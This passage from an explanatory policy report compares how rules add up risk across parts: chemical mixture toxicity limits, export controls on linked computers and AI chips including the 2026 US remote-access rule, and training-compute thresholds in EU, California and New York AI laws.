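| Melamine and cyanuric acid | Human kidney cells | 0.05 |
| Chromium(VI) and cadmium | Growth of algae | 0.13 |
| Four chemicals that disrupt male development | Genital malformations in live rats | 0.25 |

The paraben result is doubtful because other laboratories found no such departure from additivity in similar tests. In the rat experiment, the same mixture had an additive effect on two other signs of disrupted development. The water flea result is better supported because azoles and pyrethroids have repeatedly shown synergistic effects, including at concentrations that occur in the environment.

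These percentages do not represent the mixtures that people and wildlife encounter. Researchers often test pairs that they already suspect of synergy, which raises the number of synergies found. About 62 per cent of the 1,220 experiments used only two chemicals, and only 6.3 per cent tested typical environmental concentrations. *Mixture Toxicity in Human Health* (2026) describes a continuing debate and cites a report of synergy between some PFAS, a group of very persistent industrial chemicals, and other hormone disruptors at levels within the range of human exposure.

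Even the additive results are imprecise for a legal threshold. A mixture classed as additive could produce its effect at a sum of 0.6 or 1.8.

### Factory air and pesticide labels

Under the US rule for workplace air, each substance's concentration is divided by its exposure limit, and the sum of these ratios may not exceed 1. Industrial hygienists generally add only substances that affect the same organ or body system, and assess the others separately. The Seveso rules similarly use a separate sum for each hazard group.

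Suppose the air in a workshop contains two solvents that slow the nervous system, at 0.5 and 0.3 of their limits, and a dust that scars the lungs, at 0.4. The total is 0.8 for the nervous system and 0.4 for the lungs, both below 1, so the air is acceptable. If all three were added together, the total would be 1.2, and the employer would have to reduce an exposure that may not be excessive for the nervous system or the lungs.

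Exposure to several chemicals is common at work. *MiXie, an Online Tool for Better Health Assessment of Workers* (2022) cites a 2017 French survey in which about 15 per cent of private-sector workers had been exposed to at least three chemicals in the previous week.

Regulators also use addition in place of some animal tests. Akhtar (2026) reports in *New US EPA documents released on use of the GHS Mixtures Equation* that the EPA issued guidance in August on estimating the oral toxicity of pesticide products from their ingredients. The GHS Mixtures Equation divides each ingredient's percentage by its lethal dose, adds the results and divides 100 by the total. For example, a product might contain 20 per cent of an ingredient with a lethal dose of 500 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, and 30 per cent of one with a lethal dose of 1,500. The total is 0.04 + 0.02 = 0.06, so the product's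 estimated lethal dose is 100 ÷ 0.06, or about 1,670 milligrams per kilogram.

The calculation avoids animal testing, but it would underestimate the toxicity of a product in which one ingredient makes another more toxic. Backhaus and colleagues say that significant departures from addition occur mainly in mixtures of a few chemicals at high concentrations, such as pesticide formulations.

### The EU's proposed mixture factor

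An employer can measure the air in a workshop, but nobody has an inventory of the chemicals in a river or in a person's blood. They come from thousands of products, and no single manufacturer knows the total. Under REACH, the EU's main law on chemicals, most substances are therefore assessed one at a time. The expected exposure to each substance is divided by a safe level, and the result, called the risk quotient, may be as high as 1.

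The mixture assessment factor, or mixture allocation factor (MAF), would lower that maximum to 1 divided by the factor. Backhaus and colleagues compare the total acceptable risk to a cup that all the chemicals have to share. If five chemicals each fill no more than a fifth of the cup, it cannot overflow. The values under discussion range from 5 to 100, and they suggest starting with 5.

A factor of 5 would limit each chemical's risk quotient to 0.2, so a chemical at 0.3 would have to come down to 0.2, while one at 0.1 could stay as it is. The method's main attraction is that regulators can use it without knowing what else is present, but this is also its weakness. Ten chemicals at 0.2 would comply and still add up to 2, while a chemical at 0.5 would have to be cut by more than half even if it were the only one present.

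The main scientific objection is that the harm remains unproven. In *The "EU chemicals strategy for sustainability" questions regulatory toxicology*, Herzler, Marx-Stoelting and colleagues (2021) accept that the effects of chemicals with common or linked mechanisms can add in the laboratory. But they knew of no report showing that accidental mixtures of chemicals, each below its legal limit, cause harm of wider relevance. They also point out that much of the evidence comes from non-standard cell tests or from models that assume addition.

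Backhaus and colleagues reply that legal limits are not true no-effect levels. They say the safety margins in those limits barely cover the uncertainty about single chemicals, although some critics argue that the margins already cover mixtures. They also cite a study of declining sperm quality in which combined exposures exceeded the acceptable total by 5 to 100 times. That calculation assumes that doses add, so it shows how large the problem would be if they do but cannot confirm that they do. The animal experiments are more direct evidence against the objection, but they do not show how often people are exposed to such mixtures.

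The European Commission proposed the mixture assessment factor in its 2020 chemicals strategy. In June 2025, Rudén wrote to the Commission on behalf of 250 scientists to support it (*European Researchers Urge Introduction of the Mixture Assessment Factor*). According to *Too little, too late*, a statement from the environmental campaign group EEB, the Commission was considering a factor for high-volume substances only, as the chemical industry association Cefic had asked.

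The wider REACH revision then stalled. National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026) reports that the Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board rejected a first draft in September 2025, and that on 27 April 2026 Commissioner Jessika Roswall told members of the European Parliament there would be no proposal. Her reason, according to Ranger's *EU REACH regulation* (2026), was that industry needed certainty and predictability. The German chemical industry association welcomed the decision.

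The Commission can still amend the annexes to REACH through a committee of member states. In August its environment department publicised the paper by Backhaus and colleagues in *Researchers call for greater consideration of chemical mixtures* (European Commission, 2026), but added that no major changes to REACH were expected soon. Lorusso wrote in September, in *Is the Mixture Assessment Factor Still on the REACH Agenda?* (2026), that EU law did not require the factor and that it was unclear which amendments the Commission would pursue.

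### When a sum counts too much or too little

Adding doses is soundest when chemicals share a mechanism. The rat experiments also support adding when chemicals act by different mechanisms but cause the same injury. When the mechanisms are unrelated, adding can overstate the danger. According to Martin and colleagues, the error is usually small for two or three chemicals and becomes large only in mixtures of more than three or four. A regulator who adds up dozens of unrelated substances could therefore control mixtures that are fairly safe.

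A sum underestimates the hazard when one chemical makes another more toxic. If the effect is moderate, the regulator could compensate by lowering the limit on the sum from 1 to 0.5. That would not help with piperonyl butoxide, which pesticide makers add to pyrethroids to make them deadlier to insects. It does little harm alone, so its ratio is close to zero and it hardly changes the sum. Martin and colleagues could not recalculate experiments of this kind, so their figures leave out the cases where a sum is least accurate.

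They recommend using addition as the default and paying special attention to classes of chemicals known to interact, such as azoles with pyrethroids. For those pairs, the regulator has to know which chemicals are present together as well as how much of each.

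## Export controls on computers that can be linked together

Unlike chemicals, which can interact without anyone intending it, computers combine their power only when someone connects them, and a slow connection wastes much of it. During the Cold War the United States and its allies restricted exports of powerful computers, which could help a rival design nuclear weapons or break codes. They set a threshold for each machine, so a buyer who could not get one above the threshold could try linking several below it. Governments have been trying to decide how to count linked machines for more than thirty years.

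### Composite theoretical performance

From 1991 the allies rated computers by composite theoretical performance (CTP), measured in millions of theoretical operations per second, or Mtops. The exporter began with the highest rate at which each processor could calculate, and adjusted it for word length, the number of bits the processor handled at once:

L = 1/3 + (word length ÷ 96)

The adjustment is 1 for a 64-bit processor and 2/3 for a 32-bit one. A 32-bit processor that could do 1,500 million operations a second therefore had a theoretical performance (TP) of 1,000 Mtops. For a machine with several processors, the exporter combined the ratings:

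CTP = TP₁ + C₂ × TP₂ + … + Cₙ × TPₙ

The fastest processor counted in full, and a coefficient C reduced the contribution of each of the others. If the processors shared one memory, C was 0.75. If each had its own memory and they exchanged data over channels, the exporter multiplied 0.75 by the channels' data rate divided by 20 megabytes per second, up to a maximum of 1. The table applies this to four processors of 1,000 Mtops each:

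| Connection | C | Combined rating (Mtops) |
|---|---|---|
| Shared memory | 0.75 | 3,250 |
| Channels at 20 megabytes per second or more | 0.75 | 3,250 |
| Channels at 10 megabytes per second | 0.375 | 2,125 |
| Channels at 2 megabytes per second | 0.075 | 1,225 |
| Ordinary local area network | None | No combined rating |

From 1996, a US exporter needed a licence to sell a computer above 2,000 Mtops (millions of theoretical operations per second) to a military buyer, or above 7,000 Mtops to a civilian one, in about 50 countries that included China, Russia and India. Selling the four processors to a military buyer in one of these countries would have required a licence if they were linked by fast channels, but not if they were linked by the slowest ones.

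For processors with separate memories, the discount also grew with the size of the machine. The coefficient fell to 0.60 from the 33rd processor, 0.45 from the 65th and 0.30 from the 257th, before any reduction for slow channels. Sixty-four processors of 1,000 Mtops on fast channels therefore had a rating of 43,450 Mtops, about two-thirds of their combined total. The allies were trying to account for the time that processors sharing a task spend waiting for data from one another.

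The last row of the table was the weak point in the rules. Exporters were not to calculate a combined rating for computers joined by a local area network, such as office Ethernet, or by any connection that relied on software. A thousand personal computers on one network therefore counted legally as separate small computers.

### Clusters of ordinary computers

In 1994 Thomas Sterling and Donald Becker, at a NASA centre, linked 16 personal-computer processors by Ethernet and ran them as one machine, which they named Beowulf. The parts were on general sale and much of the software was free. In 1998 the Los Alamos weapons laboratory built a cluster called Avalon the same way for about $150,000, and it ranked among the 500 fastest supercomputers in the world.

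In *Building on the Basics* (1995), a study for the US government, Seymour Goodman, Peter Wolcott and Grey Burkhart argued that export controls make sense only if some important military work needs more computing power than a rival can get without permission. They therefore looked for the level below which computers were too small, too numerous and too widely sold to track. They put it at 4,000 to 5,000 Mtops in 1995 and expected it to reach about 7,000 by 1997. The 7,000 figure became the civilian limit. In 1998 GAO objected that the study had little empirical evidence that such machines could not be controlled.

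In a second study in 1998, Goodman and Wolcott, now with Patrick Homer, examined machines that customers could enlarge themselves. A buyer could order a configuration below the limit and add processor boards later. The researchers proposed rating such a machine by its "end-user attainable performance", the performance of the most powerful configuration that a customer could assemble unaided. A machine shipped with 4 processors and room for 16 would count as having 16.

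This works where the machine's design limits its growth. A cluster has no such limit, because its owner can always add more computers and network switches. Defenders of the old measure argued that clusters were poor at many of the jobs that mattered. The search for the key to a code can be split into independent pieces, so a thousand networked computers do it almost a thousand times as fast as one. But in a simulation of an explosion, each region depends at every step on its neighbours, so processors on a slow network would spend most of their time waiting for data. The right discount therefore depended on the task as well as the connection, and the formula did not account for the task. As networks became faster, the defenders' argument also applied to fewer tasks.

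In its December 2000 report *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective*, GAO found that the controls applied to individual machines and so could not stop a country from linking many uncontrolled computers into a system more powerful than the limit allowed. GAO also considered the Mtops measure out of date and recommended that the Secretary of Defense convene experts to look for alternatives.

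Meanwhile the government kept raising the limit, to 28,000 Mtops in 2000, 85,000 in 2001 and 190,000 in 2002. For exporters, each increase kept ordinary business servers below the limit as processors improved. The increases did not address clusters, and they let buyers build them from more powerful machines.

### Adjusted peak performance

In April 2006 the United States replaced CTP with adjusted peak performance (APP), measured in weighted teraflops. A teraflop is a trillion floating-point operations a second, the kind of arithmetic that scientific simulations use. The formula is a weighted sum:

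APP = W₁ × R₁ + W₂ × R₂ + … + Wₙ × Rₙ

R is a processor's peak rate for 64-bit floating-point arithmetic. W is 0.9 for a vector processor, which applies one instruction to a long row of numbers, and 0.3 for any other processor. Exporters no longer had to adjust for word length, data channels or a processor's place in the list.

The old measure had become laborious to use, and it gave high ratings to mass-market processors. The new weights were meant to separate specialised supercomputers from systems built from those processors. An ordinary processor of that period running at 4 billion operations a second would contribute 0.0012 weighted teraflops, so it would take 625 of them to reach the new limit of 0.75. A vector processor twice as fast would contribute 0.0072, so 105 would exceed the limit.

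A separate provision of the rule covers electronic assemblies, such as processor boards, that are specially designed to be combined. If the combination would exceed the limit, each board needs a licence even when exported alone. But a board is exempt if the largest configuration of its product family stays within the limit. For example, a board of 0.1 weighted teraflops built to work in groups of 16 would fall under the 2006 control because the group reaches 1.6, but an equally fast board for a product that takes at most four would not.

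This provision, which had a counterpart under CTP, applies to an item based on the larger system it could become part of. It is the closest these rules come to an aggregation rule for components, but it depends on the designer's purpose. General-purpose servers are not covered because they are not specially designed for aggregation, even though thousands of them can be linked to form a supercomputer. The new measure also kept the exclusion for local area networks. The 2006 reform stopped trying to control clusters of commodity machines and concentrated on hardware that was still hard to obtain.

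### Limits on a single AI chip

Developers train large AI models on thousands of identical chips, most of them made by the US company Nvidia. The training calculations use numbers of 16 bits or fewer, which adjusted peak performance (APP) does not count. In October 2022 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls at the Commerce Department, therefore set limits for the chips themselves.

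The main measure is total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak rate in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the bit length of those operations. Nvidia's H100 does about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. A chip designed for data centres comes under the strictest control if its TPP is 4,800 or more.

The 2022 version of the limit also tested connection speed, covering a chip only if it could exchange data with others at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia responded with the A800, which had the computing power of its restricted A100 chip but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second. The test was a reasonable way to target the chips best suited to large clusters, but a somewhat slower link made little difference to what a buyer could build. In October 2023, BIS dropped the test and added a limit on performance density, which is the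 TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. The strictest control now applies to chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 if their performance density is at least 5.92.

BIS wanted to stop buyers from replacing one restricted chip with several small ones. Suppose a chip of 800 square millimetres has a TPP of 4,800, which gives a density of 6. If the manufacturer divides it into three, each third has a TPP of 1,600 and still has a density of 6, so all three remain controlled. If it divides the chip into four, each quarter has a TPP of 1,200 and is not controlled. The density test means that a chip must be divided into more pieces to avoid the controls, but it does not add up the performance of those pieces.

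A limit on each chip therefore does little to limit a cluster's total performance. Nvidia designed the H20 for China with a TPP of about 2,370, just below the level at which a chip of its density would have come under a lesser control. The United States did not require a licence for the H20 until April 2025. Ten thousand H20s have a total TPP of 23.7 million, compared with 15.8 million for a thousand H100s. The larger cluster costs more because it needs more space, electricity and networking, but a government or a large company can afford it.

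BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) has since made it possible to export some much stronger chips to China. BIS considers applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and limited memory bandwidth. For each product, the total TPP shipped to China may not exceed half of the total shipped to customers in the United States. This limit rises and falls with American sales, so it keeps China behind the United States but does not set a maximum size for the clusters Chinese companies may build.

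### The yearly allowance of 2025

The Biden administration had tried to count chips by recipient. In the administration's last days, BIS issued the *AI Diffusion Rule*, which extended licensing for advanced chips to the whole world. The law firm Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) lists three new exceptions, including an allowance for small buyers. Each calendar year, a recipient outside the arms-embargoed countries could get chips with a combined TPP of up to 26.9 million, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence.

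This rule aggregated computing power, because chips from different suppliers counted towards the same total and a recipient could not avoid it by buying weaker chips. But the total covered a single year and left out chips the recipient already had, so a company that used its full allowance for five years would own 134.5 million TPP, or about 8,500 H100s.

The allowance also let computing power accumulate across recipients. Most countries had a national cap of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, equal to about 50,000 H100s. Shipments under the allowance did not count towards the cap, in order to spare universities and small companies the paperwork. If thirty companies in one country had each used a single year's allowance, together they would have received 807 million TPP, more than the national cap for all three years.

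Nobody found out whether buyers would have exploited this. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, but on 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule and not enforce it, according to the trade-law notice *BIS to rescind rule on export controls for AI chips*.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

All these limits applied to shipments of chips, so a Chinese company that could not buy H100s could still rent them in a foreign data centre and use them over the internet. Since November 2023 its overseas subsidiaries had also needed a licence to receive such chips, as *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026) explains. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), traces the gap for rentals to a January 2009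 advisory opinion, in which BIS concluded that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to export controls. BIS repeated that view in 2014.

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim rule that took effect on 19 November, closes much of this gap. It requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if the party involved knows that they will go into a data centre that provides a "significant" volume of computing power to certain companies. These are companies that have their headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in Macau or in a group of arms-embargoed countries that includes China. The licence is still for the chips, but whether one is required now depends on who uses them.

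"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total, which is about 760 H100s. Only the capacity that the data centre provides to the companies concerned counts, so a large data centre that rents them a hundred chips stays below the threshold.

TPP is a rate, and the threshold doesn't account for how long a customer uses the capacity. A customer that rents 11 million TPP for a year is below the threshold but can do more than five times as many calculations as one that rents 24 million for a month, which is above it. At 16-bit precision, capacity just under the threshold performs at most 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. If a developer used 40 per cent of that capacity for a year, it would complete about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, close to the 10²⁵ at which EU law presumes that a model poses systemic risk.

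### Sites, accounts and affiliates

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule also adds up capacity across "linked data centers", which are facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Counting facilities together on the basis of digital links alone reverses the approach of the 1990s, when computers connected through an ordinary network or software were not counted together.

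Sites without such links are counted separately, even if they have the same owner or customer. A Chinese developer could rent 10 million TPP from each of three unconnected data centres, for a total of 30 million, without any of the centres needing a licence.

The boundary suits the training of a single model, in which the chips have to exchange results constantly. It is less suited to running finished models, because a company that uses thousands of copies to answer separate requests, or to attack separate computer networks, can spread them across data centres with little loss. BIS gives both training and running advanced models as reasons for the rule, so by its own reasoning the risk extends to computing capacity that the threshold does not count together.

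Splitting computing capacity between accounts matters less than splitting it between sites, because the rule covers direct and indirect access by or for a company. Two accounts that the same customer holds at one data centre should therefore count together, as should capacity it rents through a reseller. The exporter has to investigate its customers' ownership, including indirect control by Chinese owners.

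The ultimate-parent test covers foreign affiliates. A Singapore company with a parent in Beijing counts as a Chinese customer, so moving a contract to such a subsidiary does not avoid the rule. Whether the subsidiary's use is added to that of its sister companies, or of unrelated Chinese customers, is a separate question. BIS refers in one place to significant computing power supplied to "companies", which suggests one total for all the covered customers at a data centre, and in another to access for "an entity", which suggests a total for each customer.

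| Supply to covered companies | Combined TPP | Above the threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| One company, 13 million at one site | 13 million | Yes |
| One company, 7 million at each of two linked sites | 14 million | Yes |
| One company, 7 million at each of two unlinked sites | 14 million | No |
| Two unrelated companies, 7 million each at one site | 14 million | Only if their use is added together |

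A single total would be easier to enforce, because data centre operators would not have to work out which of their Chinese customers are connected. It would also cover small companies that have nothing to do with one another. Morrison Foerster identifies the threshold and the aggregation method as key issues for public comments, which are due by 19 January 2027. The firm advises operators with several sites to consider separating the capacity that serves covered customers from the rest.

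The threshold continues to apply after the sale. If a data centre starts with European customers and later gives Chinese ones more than 12 million TPP, its owner or operator needs a licence at that point. Data centres already above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue the service. The rule also removes the export regulations' usual exemption for foreign products with a small share of American content, so a controlled chip in a foreign-made server still counts.

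### Objections to the rule

One legal objection is that companies built data centres for Chinese tenants while BIS's published view was that renting out computing power was not an export. Morrison Foerster calls the agency's statements about the legal status of those arrangements "significant but contestable". BIS describes the new control as a logical extension of the old ones, since a Chinese company would have needed a licence to receive the same chips. That is a good argument for changing the rule, but it does not show that the earlier rentals were unlawful.

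How the rule was written has also drawn criticism. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow of the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen this happen to a BIS rule. This may help explain the rule's loose wording on customers, but it has no bearing on whether the threshold is in the right place.

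Data-centre operators object to the cost. Even before the rule, Nvidia had reportedly told cloud customers to earn at least 51 per cent of their revenue outside China. One of them said this would "definitely hurt business", according to *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026). A limit on revenue share is a poor substitute for a limit on total computing power, because a large provider could meet Nvidia's test while renting far more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies, and a small one could fail it with a few dozen chips. After the rule came out, Nvidia warned its customers that serving Chinese clients could expose them to lawsuits, according to *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* (Morales, 2026).

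BIS has tried to limit the burden by exempting commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people, because it says they do not pose the same threat. But these systems often run on the same chips that train language models, so the exemption depends on the operator knowing what its customer is running.

Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) argue in *No Red Flags*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, that the rule misses the main routes. They point out that a Chinese company may still build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad. BIS's rule covers data centres "wherever located", but it regulates exports and transfers abroad, so it normally doesn't apply to chips that stay in the United States.

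Nanos and colleagues also estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China itself. The threshold of 12 million TPP corresponds to roughly one megawatt of H100s, including their servers and cooling, so the smuggled chips would exceed it more than a thousandfold. Part of the evidence for this estimate is that China reports importing servers from Taiwan worth 75 times as much as those Taiwan reports exporting to China. Taiwan records exports by first destination and China records imports by where they were made, so a Taiwanese server that travels through Malaysia appears only in the Chinese figures. The gap includes general-purpose servers that need no licence, but shipments linked to Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 a unit, which Nanos and colleagues consider too high for anything but AI servers.

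To counter smuggling, the rule now requires a licence to export any quantity of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States and the exporter files reports. BIS has in effect gone back to controlling each chip sent to those five countries, because it does not trust the count of how many chips end up where.

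## Training-compute thresholds in AI law

Export controls are based on the number of chips a company can use, while AI laws in Europe and the United States are based on the number of calculations that went into training a single model, whichever chips performed them. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. California and New York set the threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶. Each of these laws adds up a model's training over time, so a developer can't stay below the threshold by splitting its own work into stages, but none of them combines the totals for different models.

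A developer can estimate training compute before training starts. For a common type of language model, it is about 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters (the values that the model adjusts as it learns) and D is the number of tokens (short pieces of text) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is 60% of the EU threshold.

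### The two tiers of the AI Act

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the Commission's interpretation of the Act. The lower tier covers general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks. As a rough test, the Commission includes any model trained with more than 10²³ FLOP that can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Their providers must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The provider is normally the company that develops a model, or has one developed, and markets it under its own name.

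The upper tier begins above 10²⁵ FLOP, where providers must also evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. A provider can try to rebut the presumption by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. It cannot rely on its safeguards to do this, because the Commission considers that a model with good safeguards still poses the risks they are meant to control.

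Providers have to estimate the total training compute before the main training run and notify the Commission within two weeks if the model will pass the threshold. If the estimate is below the threshold, they must keep monitoring the total for the rest of the model's life.

The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The EU amended the Act in May 2026. The European Parliament's research note *AI Act* (2025, since updated) describes the amendments as a response to practical problems such as missing standards and the setting up of national authorities.

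### What a provider has to count

As a general rule, the Commission wants providers to count all the computation that contributes to a model's capabilities. The guidelines give examples on both sides of the line:

| Activity | Counted towards 10²⁵? |
|---|---|
| Main training run (pre-training) | Yes |
| Later training by the same provider, before or after release | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded samples | Yes |
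| Training the models whose weights (learned parameters) the provider merges | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training a parent model for distillation | No |
| Training reward models, which score another model's answers | No |
| Safety tests and failed experiments | No |

Suppose a company builds the 100-billion-parameter model from the earlier example in four stages:

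| Stage | Compute (FLOP) | Share of the threshold | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 6.0 × 10²⁴ | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Generating private synthetic data | 1.5 × 10²⁴ | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| Reinforcement learning (training by reward) | 2.0 × 10²⁴ | 0.20 | 0.95 |
| Fine-tuning after release | 0.9 × 10²⁴ | 0.09 | 1.04 |

The company releases the model in the lower tier, and the last and smallest stage moves it into the upper one.

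The measurement is less exact than the table suggests. The Commission accepts estimates within 30 per cent of the reported figure, so a reported total of 0.95 could be 1.2. That error is larger than the contribution of any stage except pre-training. Providers can estimate compute from the hardware they used or from the model's design. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the EU's Joint Research Centre, found that the two methods differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. It recommended that providers report both estimates and that the regulator use their geometric mean.

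The exclusions can also determine a model's tier. The Commission leaves out public synthetic data because a provider may be unable to tell it from other material on the internet. Read literally, this exclusion lets the company in the example publish its own synthetic data, subtract 0.15 and stay in the lower tier at 0.89 with the same model.

Distillation, in which a small "student" model learns from the outputs of a larger "parent", has a larger effect. Suppose the parent took 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, five times the threshold. Another company uses 1 × 10²⁴ FLOP to generate private outputs from it and 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train a student on them. The student's total is 0.3 of the threshold, although it may have acquired much of the parent's ability. The guidelines define a model broadly, so they may cover the student as a later stage of the parent if one company makes both, but not if an outsider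 makes the student.

Adding up training compute overstates the effect of merging models, though it can greatly understate the effect of distillation. If a company averages the weights of two models that each took 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the merged model counts as 1.2 times the threshold. Erben and colleagues point out that its abilities do not grow in proportion, and they worry that the rule could discourage a useful technique.

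### When another company modifies the model

The running total covers compute used by the original provider or on its behalf. Under the Commission's rule, any other company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of the new version if the modification takes more than a third of the original model's training compute. The Commission chose a relative limit because training on the same amount of new data takes more compute for a large model than for a small one.

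If the original model was in the upper tier, the new version is too, and the modifier takes on the safety duties. The modifier needs to document only what it changed. For a model outside the upper tier, the guidelines define training compute more narrowly, as the computation that directly updates the parameters, so the one-third comparison excludes the compute used to make synthetic data.

If a modifier does not know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it, the Commission sets the threshold at a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for upper-tier models and a third of 10²³ FLOP for the rest. For a lower-tier model that actually took 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the threshold is then about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP instead of 3 × 10²⁴, roughly 90 times lower. A modifier that uses relatively little compute can therefore come under the rules because the original developer kept its training compute secret.

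The one-third rule leaves a gap just below the 10²⁵ threshold. Suppose company A trains a model with 9.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP and company B adds 2.9 × 10²⁴. The total is 1.19 × 10²⁵, but A does not have to count B's work, and B has used slightly less than a third of A's compute, so under the guidelines neither company has to notify the Commission. If B had used 3.1 × 10²⁴, it would have become the provider and had to count A's training compute as well, which would put it in the upper tier at 1.21 × 10²⁵. A series of companies could each add a little less than a third and take the total much higher.

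The Commission's *General FAQ* says it expects modifiers to reach a third only in exceptional circumstances at present, and figures from Erben and colleagues support that. They guess that one stage of fine-tuning for Meta's Llama 3 405B used about 1 per cent as much compute as pre-training. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 20 per cent of the compute for its R1 model on the later training that taught it to reason. That is a quarter of what it used for pre-training, so a separate company would not have become a provider if it had done that later training.

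A small modification can still matter. Erben and colleagues cite a model with 1.3 billion parameters whose accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems rose from 45 to 68 per cent after fine-tuning that used about 2 per cent of the original compute. The test was narrow, and small models like this one seem less flexible across subjects than large ones. Still, the result is some evidence against using the amount of extra compute to judge how far a model's abilities have changed. The Commission's underlying test is whether a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk have changed significantly, and it calls the one-third figure only an indicative criterion.

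### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its threshold of 10²⁶ operations covers the original training run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). A developer that trains a model with 8 × 10²⁵ operations and later adds 3 × 10²⁵ therefore exceeds the threshold.

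The law is less clear when two companies split the work. SB 53 defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power on the model to pass the limit. If one company supplies the 8 × 10²⁵ and another the 3 × 10²⁵, neither passes the limit by itself. California has no equivalent of the one-third rule that would assign the finished model to the second company.

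The law places its heaviest duties on large frontier developers, which must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains that catastrophic risk includes a model contributing to 50 or more deaths or serious injuries, or to at least $1 billion in damage. A developer is large if it and its affiliates had combined revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A laboratory with $200 million in revenue counts as large if its parent company has another $400 million.

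Adding affiliates' revenue prevents a group from avoiding the duties by placing its laboratory in a small subsidiary. Combined revenue indicates whether a developer can afford to comply but has little to do with how dangerous the model is. A start-up with almost no revenue could train a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and have only the lighter duties.

New York's RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The state has already opened a registration portal, and Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) gives the maximum fines as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, which will apply from 2027.

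The original New York bill went further than California's in two respects. It covered models distilled from a frontier model, even if their own training used far fewer than 10²⁶ operations. According to A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, the definition of distillation included training a smaller model on a larger one's output to give it similar capabilities. The bill also added up a company's spending on different models, defining a large developer as one that had spent more than $5 million on compute for a single frontier model and more than $100 million in aggregate.

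That total mattered mainly for distilled models, because any other frontier model had to cost more than $100 million in compute by itself. A company with twelve distilled models that each cost $9 million would have reached $108 million and become a large developer.

New York dropped both provisions in March 2026. According to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the amended act uses California's approach to frontier models and the same $500 million revenue test, again including affiliates. This makes compliance easier for companies that operate in both states, but these laws no longer have a provision that combines several models, or one that covers a smaller successor that inherits a frontier model's abilities.

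### Several models in one system

A company might build a research assistant from four different models, each trained with 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 0.4 of the EU threshold. It might then add a web browser, a tool for running code and a scaffold that passes work between the models. If the Act added these fractions as the Seveso Directive does for chemicals, the assistant would be at 1.6 times the threshold. The Act does not add them, so none of the four models is in the upper tier on the basis of compute. California and New York would not add them either.

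But a plain sum would be hard to defend. Models trained on similar text learn similar things, so a fourth model may add far less than a quarter of the assistant's ability. Ten copies of one model can divide up a task, even though they need only one training run. A browser has no training compute, so its ratio would be zero however much it helped. A sum of toxic doses likewise undercounts the pesticide additive piperonyl butoxide, because it leaves out how much the additive strengthens the pesticide.

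The AI Act has separate rules for AI systems, and a company that builds a system from other companies' models can become the system's provider. But the strictest of these rules depend mainly on the system's purpose, such as screening job applicants. The research assistant would not be classed as high-risk merely because combining its parts made it more capable.

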